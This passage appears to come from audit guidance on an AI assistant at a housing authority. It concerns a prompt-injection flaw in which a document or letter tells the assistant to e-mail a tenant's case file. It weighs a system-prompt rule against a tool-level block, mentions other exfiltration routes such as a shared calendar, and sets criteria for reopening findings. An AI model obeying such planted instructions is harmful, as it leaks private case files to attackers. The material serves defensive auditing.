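The authority can fix the flaw in two ways. It can add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to follow instructions in a document to e-mail a case file, but this relies on the model to refuse. Or it can change the e-mail tool to reject every message in a conversation that includes outside text, so the tool won't send the case file even if the model follows the instructions in the letter.

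OWASP applies the same distinction to search tools that fetch documents for a model. If the tool returns a file that the user has no right to see, such as a neighbour's case file, the tool fails the test even if the model then does not use the file, because the data has already left the protected area.

The auditor needs different evidence for each fix. For the e-mail tool, he can inspect the settings and check that the tool rejects forged requests from conversations that contain an uploaded document, a stored letter or a hostile file name. For the new line in the prompt, he would need to repeat the attacks many times and try new ones, and the result would apply only to that prompt and that model.

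The auditor should also check that the authority hasn't left the assistant another way to send information out. Blocking e-mail won't be enough if the assistant can also post messages to a shared calendar. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to request a list of each agent's permitted actions and the interfaces it can use, and to verify that technical limits enforce the list.

Limits on access make the assistant less useful. With e-mail blocked after an upload, a tenant can no longer send in a payslip and ask the assistant to forward it to her solicitor. The authority would still need to test for false advice. But the block would be a sound reason to close the finding about stolen case files, whereas a new line in the prompt would need extensive tests first.

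### When to reopen a closed finding

The auditor should reopen a finding if the fix never worked or has stopped working. If the fix was a line in the prompt, a new model or a rewritten prompt could undo it. If the authority changed the e-mail tool, the auditor should check again when the tool or its permissions change. The closing record should therefore state the version, the routes tested and the type of fix.

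An expired risk acceptance is also a reason to reopen a finding. If the chief executive accepted the risk for six weeks and the assistant is still running without a test in week seven, the authority no longer has a valid exception.

A new route usually calls for a new finding. Suppose version 4 reads incoming e-mail and nobody has tested that route. The earlier tests of uploaded documents are still valid, but the authority has broken rule 7 again. The auditor should also reopen the version 2 finding, because its corrective action was supposed to prevent another launch without a full test.

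At each surveillance audit, certification auditors must review what the client has done about earlier nonconformities. They can also visit at short notice after a complaint or a change. The certification body must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. An internal auditor has no certificate to suspend, so the authority's audit committee would have to decide whether to take the assistant offline.
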